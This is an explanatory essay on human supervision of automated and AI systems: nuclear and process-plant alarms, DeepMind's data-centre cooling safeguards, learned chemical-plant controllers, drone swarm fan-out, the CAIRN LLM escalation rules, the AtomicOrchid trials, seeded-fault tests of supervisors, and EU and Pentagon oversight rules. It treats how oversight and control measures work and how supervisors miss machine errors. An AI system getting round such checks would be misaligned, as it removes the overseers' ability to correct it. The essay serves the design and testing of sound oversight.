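Engineers often estimate risk by multiplying how often a hazard begins by the chance that each protective layer fails. If a drum starts to overfill once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100, the drum will overflow about once in 10,000 years. One miss in ten is a common assumption when the response is simple and practised and the operator has enough time.

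During an alarm flood, the operator might miss half the alarms instead. The estimate would then be once in 2,000 years, five times as often, even though the equipment is just as reliable. A Digital Refining white paper reports that some plants assign operators unrealistic failure rates, particularly where alarms already exceed the manageable maximum. Multiplying failure rates also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the alarm uses the same sensor as the control loop, one bad reading defeats both.

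Nuclear regulators limit reliance on operators more directly. German rules require automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of any accident that the plant is designed to withstand, without action by the crew. Several other European countries apply a similar rule. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times to allow for operators to respond, which depend on the type of accident. US regulators can accept a shorter time if analysis and simulator trials show that crews finish with time to spare. Some newer designs can go much longer without operator action. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside power.

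These rules restrict what the safety case may assume, but they can't prevent the crew from intervening harmfully. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded. Within about five minutes, operators cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, because they believed the reactor had too much. Part of the core melted. A thirty-minute period in which the crew doesn't have to act is therefore most useful if they spend it working out what has happened.

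### Does automation make control-room crews worse at taking over?

Alarms work only if operators can still act when the automation can no longer control the process. In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but made takeovers worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Nearly all their evidence came from laboratory tasks, and studies of nuclear control rooms have produced different results.

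Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) re-examined four simulator studies, three from the Halden research programme in Norway and one from the French electricity company EDF. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Researchers searched the data for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew was in the loop. After experts had examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. However, the study didn't compare high automation with low, so it can't measure the effect of adding more automation.

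Using data from 1998, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic scenarios by level of automation, counting how many controllers, interlocks and automatic programs were active and for how long. They could get almost any ranking, depending on which reasonable formula they used. Changing the automation in a plant also changes the work, unlike in a laboratory, where an experimenter can increase automation while keeping the task the same.

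The other two studies varied the automation of operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that crews follow. In the EDF simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or the response to failures. However, participants worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure software. The presentation describes them as mostly engineers but also as licensed operators, so it isn't clear how expert they were.

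The best of the four tests used eight licensed crews at Halden, who worked with manual procedures and with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a relief valve stuck open during a routine test, and the crew had to find the problem and close a second valve to block the leak. The fault mattered again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut down. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness rose with more automation, but the expected changes in workload and in the response to failures didn't appear.

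Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the test involved the wrong kind of failure, because a plant valve failed while the procedure software worked as intended. Such software might well improve a crew's response to a plant fault, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself becomes unavailable or gives bad advice.

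This objection has merit, although other critics of the study accepted the stuck valve as a fair example of how automation fails in practice. When the valve stayed open, the software couldn't continue to its next step. That gave the crew a clue they wouldn't have had if the software had carried on with a wrong step. The experiment therefore shows little about the silent errors that monitors find hardest to catch.

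The critics also questioned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues noted that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning had given those reports little weight, and later suggested that the crews may simply have been unfamiliar with the software.

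The remaining complaint was that the experiment was too small. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. Detecting an effect half that size with the same probability would take about 24 crews. The two researchers responded by adding data from two more scenarios, which they calculated would give a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but they still found none.

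If the trade-off is weaker in control rooms, it may be because licensed operators know the plant well enough to rebuild their understanding quickly, work in crews, and have time to respond when the process is slow. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found something similar in railway signalling. Workload fell as automation rose, even during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But in that study, too, the disruption affected the trains rather than the automation.

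An experiment could settle much of this by making the procedure software fail in two ways, once by stopping and once by silently skipping a step. Each crew's first failure should be unexpected and follow a long period of reliable service. Researchers would also need to measure routine work, test the crew's knowledge of the plant during the event instead of afterwards, and decide beforehand how small a difference they would treat as no effect. Statistical methods that weigh evidence for "no effect" against evidence for an effect would be more informative than another non-significant result.

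Such experiments stay small because licensed crews are scarce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has instead used novices in three large experiments on common control-room tasks, trying to balance realism with laboratory control. Using novices allows larger samples but can't show whether expertise protects real crews. Without better evidence, designers have no good reason to assume that professionals are immune, or that keeping a procedure manual will make them safer.

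### From approval to supervision in Google's data centres

Cooling a data centre is also process control, with pumps, chillers and cooling towers in place of reactors. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind took about two years to move this work from human approval of actions to human supervision.

In 2016 DeepMind described neural networks, trained on past sensor data, that predicted how different settings would affect energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't break the operating limits. Operators reviewed the recommendations and applied them. DeepMind reported that in a live test, energy for cooling fell by up to 40% and the site's energy overhead, the energy used for anything but computing, fell by 15%. At a site where that overhead is 12% of the computing energy, a 15% cut saves about 1.6% of the total energy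 bill, which is still a lot of money for Google.

According to DeepMind, operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the load over more equipment, but found that applying them took too much effort. The version announced in 2018 therefore controlled the cooling directly, reading thousands of sensors and choosing new settings every five minutes. An operator who spent two minutes checking each of the 288 daily decisions would need more than nine and a half hours a day.

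Google replaced approval of each action with several safeguards:

- Operators defined the limits, and kept them narrower than the equipment required.
- The software discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions.
- The data centre's own control system checked each instruction against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.
- If the software broke a limit or lost its connection, ordinary rule-based control took over smoothly.
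- Operators could leave AI control at any time.

The local check matters most if the cloud software is wrong, because the check doesn't depend on the neural networks. However, it can only enforce limits that somebody wrote down, and it reads many of the same sensors as the cloud software.

DeepMind said that savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered data. The company measured these savings itself, against past performance at its own sites. In 2022 DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane reported smaller savings, about 9% and 13%, from later trials of learned controllers at two commercial facilities. The baseline probably explains part of the difference, since a site that already runs efficiently has less to save.

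### Learned controllers in chemical plants

Testing a learned controller in a chemical plant is risky because a bad setting can spoil the product or start a fire. In January and February 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let one run a distillation column for 35 days. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns to reach a goal by trial and error. It trained in a simulator, and experienced staff reviewed its behaviour before it ran the column.

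Conventional controllers had not managed this column well, so operators had been adjusting its valves by hand. The software had to keep a liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible while the weather changed. Yokogawa reported that all the product met its specification. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the controller permanently in 2023 after about a year of use. The companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. Because the comparison was with manual control, it doesn't show how the software would perform against a well-tuned conventional controller on an easier column.

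In 2025 Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco announced that several such controllers were together controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies reported using 10–15% less steam and chemical solvent and about 5% less electricity, with fewer manual interventions.

Learned control had therefore moved from trials into regular industrial use before 2026, but each of these examples covers one column or one processing section, in a plant that keeps its conventional controls and protection. The savings figures all come from the companies involved. A month or even a year of steady running provides little evidence of how learned control would perform in the rare upsets that alarm and shutdown layers are designed for.

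Operators who no longer set the valves by hand will lose practice, as Bainbridge warned, so they need clear instructions if the learned controller hands back control of the column. An alarm that reads "AI control off" would fail the rationalisation test because it doesn't include an action for the operator to take. The designer needs to specify which simpler controller takes over, how long it can hold the column steady, and what the operator must do within that time.

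## Deciding how many machines one person can supervise in crisis response

A plant operator can watch hundreds of control loops because most hold steady for hours. Search drones need closer attention because each keeps moving into new surroundings and may need a decision at any moment. The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how often they need help, how long each request takes and how many requests arrive together.

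### A supervised river search

Jane Cleland-Huang's group at the University of Notre Dame has worked with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, on DroneResponse, a system of drones for emergencies. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe how it would search a river for a drowning person:

1. Firefighters mark the stretch of river to search.
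2. Each drone takes off, flies its search pattern and analyses its own camera images.
3. A drone that is confident enough of a sighting raises an alert and starts following the person in the water.
4. The drone commander looks at the images and confirms or rejects the sighting, or asks for pictures from another angle.
5. The incident commander sends the rescue boat.
6. The drone commander checks that the tracking drone has enough battery, then recalls the others.

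The drone starts following before anyone answers, because following a floating log for a minute does little harm, while losing sight of a swimmer could be fatal. A person decides whether to send the boat, because sending it commits the rescuers.

People can influence the drones by giving them information, changing their permissions or issuing a direct command. For example, a drone decides whether to request a flotation device by comparing how soon the device could be delivered with how soon the boat will arrive. The boat's crew can correct their arrival time, and a commander who sees that the victim is unconscious can tell the drone that the device would be useless. Giving information takes less work than giving orders because the drones revise their own plans.

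Permissions set how much a drone may do alone. A commander might let a drone track people without confirmation after it has identified objects accurately for a while, then withdraw that permission when the weather changes to conditions its vision software wasn't trained on. A drone normally flies home when its battery runs low, but a commander can forbid this during a critical task. In a man-overboard search discussed with the US Navy, a drone that had found the victim when no other help was nearby would stay until its battery died, then land on the water and serve as a beacon.

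These rules came from workshops and early field tests. Agrawal and colleagues had not yet tried the full design with flying drones. They cite research in which frequent changes in the machines' autonomy left operators less aware of the situation, because the operators had to keep reassessing what each machine would do.

### When a drone should call

A drone that requests human review of every object it detects will overwhelm its supervisor. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) propose a system called CAIRN that decides which clues need human review. CAIRN uses a large language model to interpret the clues because nobody can list in advance everything a lost hiker might drop. The model can be inconsistent. In a search for a cyclist with a red bicycle, for example, it classified a blue bicycle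 in a picture as relevant in one answer and irrelevant in another.

CAIRN therefore combines the model's interpretation with a probability for each of five search strategies, such as searching trails or waterways. A clue that supports a strategy with strength γ multiplies that strategy's probability by 1 + γ, and the software then rescales all five to sum to 1. If the probabilities start at 65% for searching the surrounding region and 12% for searching waterways, a strong clue at the water's edge (γ = 0.8) raises waterways to only 20% and lowers the region to 59%. Switching to waterways would still go against the leading strategy, so the drone has to ask the human supervisor before doing so.

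If no strategy is clearly ahead, a drone may switch between strategies with similar probabilities and only has to inform the operator. Giving drones more freedom when the software is less certain makes sense because switching between two equally promising plans does little harm on average, while switching away from a clear favourite is more likely to be a mistake. How well the rule works depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and the researchers set these partly by judgement.

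Drones must also request operator input when an inspection would use too many resources for its likely benefit, or when separate software checks on safety, ethics and regulation give conflicting results. Hard limits on altitude, distance and battery reserve apply whatever the language model recommends.

In a simulated search with seven drones, one drone spotted a missing girl's red hat by a lake. The clue didn't outweigh the existing search strategy, so CAIRN requested approval to search the water, and a drone then found her on the shore. The simulation shows how the parts work together, but the researchers didn't compare CAIRN with an ordinary grid search or measure the operator's workload. Each language-model stage also took 30 to 45 seconds, so five in a row would take about two and a half to four minutes. The operator might therefore receive a request minutes after a drone had seen the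 clue.

### How much attention each drone needs

An operator must check each drone occasionally, even one that never requests attention. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders applied a result from communication theory to people watching dials. To follow a signal whose highest frequency is W cycles a second, an observer must look at it 2W times a second.

If a drone's height above the trees varies in cycles as short as 20 seconds, W is 0.05 and the supervisor must look every 10 seconds. If each look takes 1.5 seconds, each drone takes 15% of the supervisor's time. Six drones take 90%, and a seventh would require more time than the supervisor has. If the drones control their own height, the supervisor may only need to follow the progress of the search. If that progress varies in cycles of four minutes, one look every two minutes is enough, and each drone takes just over 1% of the supervisor's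 time.

Senders found that people did look more often at faster dials, though not often enough at the fastest and too often at the slowest. His rule also covers only signals that vary continuously. A supervisor who looks every two minutes will usually miss a hiker who is visible between two trees for four seconds, so the drone has to detect the hiker and alert the supervisor.

For the time taken by calls, roboticists use a simple estimate of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise:

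fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. If a drone has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15, the supervisor can help four other drones while it works alone, so the fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, is 5. If the supervisor also waits another 10 seconds during each interaction, perhaps for the video to load, the fan-out falls to 60/25 + 1, or 3.4, which means three drones in practice.

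The formula also assumes that the supervisor never rests. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. They suggested that performance falls sharply once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, each drone keeps the supervisor busy for 15 seconds in every 75, or 20% of the time, so a 70% limit reduces the maximum from five drones to three.

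### Why calls pile up

Calls don't arrive at convenient intervals, so drones have to queue well before the supervisor is fully occupied. If calls arrive at random and their lengths vary widely (exponentially, in the standard model), the average wait is

wait = average call length × busy share / (1 − busy share)

Suppose each drone calls about once every five minutes, a call takes 30 seconds on average, and drones keep searching and calling while they wait:

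| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 70% | 70 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from seven drones to nine nearly quadruples the wait. A 70% ceiling therefore makes sense even for a supervisor who never tires.

Simultaneous calls are worse because they don't show up in the average workload. If rain reaches seven drones together and each calls for 30 seconds of help, the last one waits three minutes for its turn. If each needs an answer within two minutes, only the first four get one in time. If this happened once an hour and there were no other calls, the supervisor would be busy less than 6% of the time, and every formula based on averages would indicate that the supervisor could handle more drones.

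A designer can reduce the damage by combining calls that have the same cause, so that seven calls about rain need only one decision from the supervisor. The software can also put the most urgent call first instead of the oldest. Each drone still needs a safe action to take if nobody answers, such as flying home while it has enough battery.

### What people miss when two drones report at once

Two simultaneous events can be too many for one supervisor. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a study in which 78 online workers each watched one 90-second recording of a drone search, and seven people with drone experience watched all five recordings. In some recordings, a drone misread its surroundings, for instance by following an object it had mistaken for a person.

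When one drone correctly reported mist, all the workers understood what it was doing. When two drones reported different events at once and one was wrong, 64% understood both actions with a short on-screen explanation, and 48% with a detailed one. Only about 20% said they had checked both video feeds. Median workload scores were 66 and 72.5 for the two recordings with one event, and about 85 for the two with simultaneous events.

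The extra detail may have distracted people from the video, though the groups were so small that the difference could be chance. There is clearer evidence that people accept false reports, since five of the seven experienced participants believed the drone that was following an object instead of a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to trust mistakes, but every recording included some explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of explanations from ordinary trust in the machine.

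A direct request for help worked better. When a drone couldn't return home safely, the screen showed a blinking controller and the words "Needs Manual control", and six of the seven experienced participants noticed and said they would take over. Nobody in the study controlled a drone, so the study didn't test whether they could have taken over in time.

Human errors during real disaster responses often affect the mission more than the aircraft. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres recorded 51 human errors over 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022. None directly caused an aircraft to fail, but human error led to four other failures. A team that counts only crashes would miss the effects of these errors.

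Designers can look for such problems before a disaster. In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, Vierhauser, Al Islam and colleagues (2021) produced diagrams that trace hazards that arise when people and drones interact, and reported that the diagrams covered a wide variety of missions. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a way to test how drones respond to expected and unexpected human inputs. A test might have the operator command a drone to return just as its software changes task.

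### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest well-documented trials come from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which aimed to give infantry units swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots for use in cities. Its final exercise was at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* by Adams, Hamell and Walker studies one team's swarm commander at that exercise.

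The commander of the 100-robot swarm gave orders for tasks, such as surveying a building, and the software chose the robots and planned their routes. A fan-out of three or five therefore does not necessarily rule out a swarm of that size. If 100 robots work in ten groups, and each group can replace a lost member by itself, the commander has ten tasks to follow. Neglect time then depends on how long a group, rather than one robot, can continue without attention.

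The researchers used wearable sensors and other measurements to estimate the commander's workload across five components, including mental, visual and physical effort. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

That is strong evidence that one trained person can direct a swarm of this size. It is weaker evidence that the person can catch errors, because a mission can succeed even if the commander overlooks several misbehaving robots. The commander also belonged to the team that built the system, and other people prepared the vehicles and changed batteries. An ordinary fire crew might need more training and would still need some of those support staff.

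More recent uses have involved much smaller groups of drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Ukrainian unit using software from the company Swarmer typically sent out three drones with a crew of three, instead of the nine people it would otherwise need. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) describes a trial of two interactive drones in two real firefighting exercises. Both examples are closer than a swarm of 100 to what a rescue service could staff now, although neither tests how many drones one person can supervise at most.

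### What the rules allow

In the United States, the usual rules for small commercial drones (Part 107) forbid one person from acting as pilot of more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this if the applicant shows the flight would be safe, which is how one pilot can run a light show with hundreds of drones. Those drones follow rehearsed routes over a closed area, so a waiver for a show is weak evidence that one pilot could safely supervise a search in which drones choose their own routes. Emergency services can request faster approval through a special process or fly under a separate authorisation for public agencies.

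In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal relied on highly automated aircraft and replaced the traditional pilot with a flight coordinator, who would monitor flights and intervene when necessary. It set no single ratio of drones to people, which makes sense because a ratio that suits parcel deliveries along fixed routes could be far too high for drones searching through smoke. Without a single ratio, somebody has to produce evidence for the ratio used in each kind of operation.

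In the European Union, an operator who wants one pilot to fly several drones generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The assessment should cover bursts of simultaneous calls for the pilot's attention as well as the average workload.

### AtomicOrchid: letting software direct the rescuers

A coordinator can also supervise machines that give orders to people. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues studied this in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (2017) using AtomicOrchid, a game in which players ran around a university campus to rescue virtual casualties and supplies from a spreading radioactive cloud. Each player was a medic, soldier, firefighter or transporter, and each rescue needed two players with the right roles. Only headquarters could see the whole cloud, and players who stayed too close to it "died".

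A planning program decided who should work together and what they should rescue. In computer simulations, it had completed 71% of tasks, and every responder had survived. A simple program that always chose the best immediate option completed 41%, and none of its responders survived.

*Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) describes the first trial, in which the program sent instructions straight to the players' phones and headquarters monitored them. Sixteen people, mostly students, took part in two 30-minute sessions. A colleague of the researchers ran headquarters in each. Players could reject an instruction, and the program then made a new plan for everyone. Headquarters could object only by sending text messages. The researchers filmed the teams and compared the recordings with the game's logs.

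Players followed 30 of the 51 instructions, but their willingness depended heavily on what the program wanted:

| Instruction | Number sent | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| New task for an existing pair | 23 | 91% |
| Form a new pair after finishing a task | 10 | 50% |
| Abandon a task already under way | 18 | 22% |

The program accounted for the walking distance when players changed partners, but not for the other difficulties. Players had to find a stranger on a map, leave the person beside them without seeming rude, and sometimes argue about whether to go. One player hesitated so long that her new partner had another task by the time she reached him. Players followed only one of the 17 instructions to join someone far away. They also didn't seem to realise that rejecting a task could change everybody else's tasks.

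Headquarters had little influence. It sent 16 messages about tasks or teams, and players acted on five. Headquarters staff said they felt they were supporting the program rather than controlling it.

For the second trial, Fischer and colleagues put headquarters in the loop. One coordinator watched the game while another requested plans from the program and approved or edited them before they reached the players. That coordinator could also stop a task or tell the program to leave a pair alone. The trial again had two sessions, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants.

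The program proposed 45 assignments. Headquarters approved 34 unchanged and added five assignments of its own. In one case, two players were already on their way to a target but hadn't both pressed "accept", so the program tried to redirect them. The coordinator saw them moving on the map and kept them on their task, and the players never learned of the proposed change.

In another intervention, a coordinator called the program's first plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud, to get the distant rescues done first. Two players died, and only one of the three rescues succeeded. At other times, headquarters approved plans quickly without discussion, which led to unnecessary changes of partner.

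| | Headquarters on the loop | Headquarters in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 47% | 77% |
| Completed | 41% | 72% |
| Targets rescued | About 72% | 70% |

Fischer and colleagues suggest that in-the-loop designs may be preferable when unforeseen problems are likely. The episodes on campus make this plausible, since a coordinator could see that two people were already busy, which the program couldn't detect. The last row of the table is less encouraging, because players rescued about the same share of the targets even though they completed a much larger share of the assignments they received.

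The completion rates are also not directly comparable, because the first trial's 41% includes every instruction the program produced, while the second trial's 72% excludes those that headquarters removed. The second trial's rate falls to 56% if it includes all 50 assignments that the program or headquarters created, and the difference between the trials is then no longer statistically significant. The significance test also treats each assignment as independent, although the same few players carried out many of them.

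The second trial also had an extra coordinator and a better phone display, which showed each task on a map. Different people probably played, and some groups may have been faster or more cooperative. With two sessions of each version, one unusual group could change the result. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the interface and the players may have affected the comparison, and warn against generalising too far.

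Headquarters in the first trial had no working veto. The second trial added both an approval requirement and buttons to stop, edit and protect assignments, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to randomly assign many teams to two versions with the same buttons and information, differing only in whether an assignment goes out when the coordinator does nothing.

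In a much larger rescue, headquarters could also end up approving assignments without properly checking them, since it was already approving one about every 90 seconds. The coordinators could instead review only the assignments that players resisted most, those that split up a pair or interrupt a task, and let the rest go out without approval.

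## Testing whether the supervisor has real control, and what the rules require

In the first AtomicOrchid trial, headquarters was on the loop in name but could do little except send text messages that players mostly ignored. Saying that a person is on the loop implies six things an assessor can test: the person has enough time, the right information, a working means to intervene, the competence to use it and the freedom to do so, and the result is still safe if the person does nothing.

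| Check | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Time from the first usable sign of trouble until the intervention takes effect, including the slowest 5% of responses | The average meets the deadline, but slow responses miss it |
| The right information | Answers to questions about what the machine is doing and will do next, with the exercise paused | Supervisors repeat what the display shows even when it is false |
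| A working means to intervene | Share of stop commands that take effect, and how quickly, including over a poor link | Nobody has tried the stop control since delivery |
| Competence | Share of unfamiliar faults that the regular staff handle correctly | Results are good just after training and poor six months later |
| Freedom to use it | Number of interventions, compared with the number that the machine's error rate calls for | Almost no interventions, or trouble for people who intervened unnecessarily |
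| A safe result if nobody acts | What the machine does when nobody answers a call, and when the link fails | It carries on regardless, or stops somewhere dangerous |

The first check applies the time-budget test to measured responses instead of estimates. The second requires questions whose answers aren't all on one screen. For example, a supervisor of a spoofed drone who reports the position shown on the map has read the display without checking it against the camera.

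Freedom to intervene is harder to observe. Pressing a stop button may halt a production line or let a target escape, and a supervisor whose manager complained about the last unnecessary stop will hesitate before the next one. This hesitation can show up in the log. Suppose a machine makes 2,000 decisions a month, 1% of them are wrong, and the supervisor should catch at least half of the errors. The log should show about ten interventions a month, and a month with none should be rarer than one in 20,000. If one occurs, either the machine has improved or errors are getting past the supervisor. A careful review of several hundred decisions would help show which.

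Checking each condition separately can make the supervisor's control look more reliable than it is. If each of the first five conditions held in 95% of emergencies, and they failed independently, all five would hold together in only 77%. They probably don't fail independently, since a tired supervisor tends to be both slower and less well informed, so combining the separate scores is guesswork. Testers therefore also have to try the whole arrangement at once.

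### Testing with seeded faults

A seeded fault is one that testers plant on purpose to see whether the supervisor deals with it. A test might go like this:

1. The testers list the faults that the supervisor is supposed to handle, and work out the last moment at which an intervention would succeed for each.
2. They plant these faults in a simulator, or send false readings to the supervisor's display while a separate system keeps the real machine safe.
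3. They give no warning, and mix the faults with long stretches of normal operation and with harmless events that look like faults.
4. They record a success only if the right intervention takes effect in time. Noticing the fault isn't enough.

The test includes harmless events to identify supervisors who stop the machine at every opportunity, because they would never miss a fault. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them.

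If a supervisor misses a share p of faults, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 59, that chance is 4.8%. A supervisor who missed 5% of faults or more would therefore pass the test less than one time in 20. This is why 59 trials without a missed intervention support, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. Lower miss rates take many more trials:

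| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The test is also hard to pass. A supervisor who misses only 2% of faults has a 30% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. Running 93 trials and allowing one miss raises that chance to 44% and is just as good at screening out bad supervisors. The testers have to fix the number of trials and permitted misses beforehand. If they keep testing until they get 59 successes in a row, almost anybody will pass eventually. If they change the display or retrain the staff after a miss, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different arrangement.

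Repeated trials with the same few people can mislead as well. Suppose one supervisor in ten always misses a certain fault and the other nine always catch it. A test with five supervisors has a 59% chance of including nobody who misses it. The test would then record no misses, however many trials each person did, although the true miss rate among staff is 10%. Testing 59 supervisors once each gives much better evidence about the whole staff than testing one supervisor 59 times.

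The result applies to real work only if the trials resemble it. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about a second faster the second time, so a test with ten faults an hour measures how people respond when they expect a fault. With one planted fault per shift, 20 supervisors could complete 59 trials in three shifts each, though many real faults are far rarer than that. Frequent tests may also lead supervisors to mistake a real fault for a planted one. They should respond to both in the same way, and the testers need a way to cancel the exercise immediately.

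Even a large number of trials tests only the faults that someone thought to plant. The list of planted faults should therefore include failures of the automation itself, such as silently skipping a step, as well as the equipment failures that designers usually think of first.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on supervision. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

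- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. But two people looking at the same misleading image can make the same mistake, as Olson described with cockpit crews.

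Neither article sets a time limit or a maximum miss rate, but Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against measures and thresholds they choose beforehand. A provider could therefore use seeded faults to show that its oversight works. A less careful provider might show that the stop button works without testing whether anybody presses it in time. Regulators and courts have not yet decided whether that would count as effective oversight.

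These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The Act's introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, so the burst-detecting software described earlier could be covered if it used AI. Cars and aircraft fall under their own safety laws, which the European Commission must bring into line with the Act's requirements. AI used only for military purposes is exempt.

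### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that American diplomats defended this vagueness at the UN in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

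Other parts of the directive are specific enough to test. Trained operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, get feedback on the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator, so it can't continue just because the operator hasn't responded.

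The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons whose operators can intervene and end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. Just Security treats this category as the closest match to "on the loop". "Operator-supervised" is the more demanding label, because a weapon with an override that works too late wouldn't meet the directive's definition.

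Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons in listed cases where they defend bases, occupied vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as missiles. The exemption makes sense because waiting for a person to act could kill the people the weapon protects. But these attacks are often too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so the exemption relies on supervision when supervisors have the least time. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in that position. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, which should include the operators.

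A weapon's category can also depend on the orders its operators follow. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, described in Just Security, as having an operator on the loop. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. Changing that procedure could therefore turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any change to the aircraft. An assessor has to check the settings and orders in force as well as the hardware.

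An approval can also go out of date. In another of Just Security's examples, a commander sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

| Check | EU AI Act | Directive 3000.09 |
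|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Implied by "effective" oversight | Operators of supervised weapons can intervene before unacceptable damage |
| The right information | People can understand the system and interpret its output | Clear interface and feedback on status |
| A working means to intervene | Override and stop control | Clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Competence | Competence and training | Training for operators |
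| Freedom to use it | Authority to oversee | "Appropriate" human judgement |
| A safe result if nobody acts | A safe halt once somebody stops the system | The weapon ends the attack or asks the operator if it can't stay within the intended limits |

### The overdue revision and the new targeting doctrine

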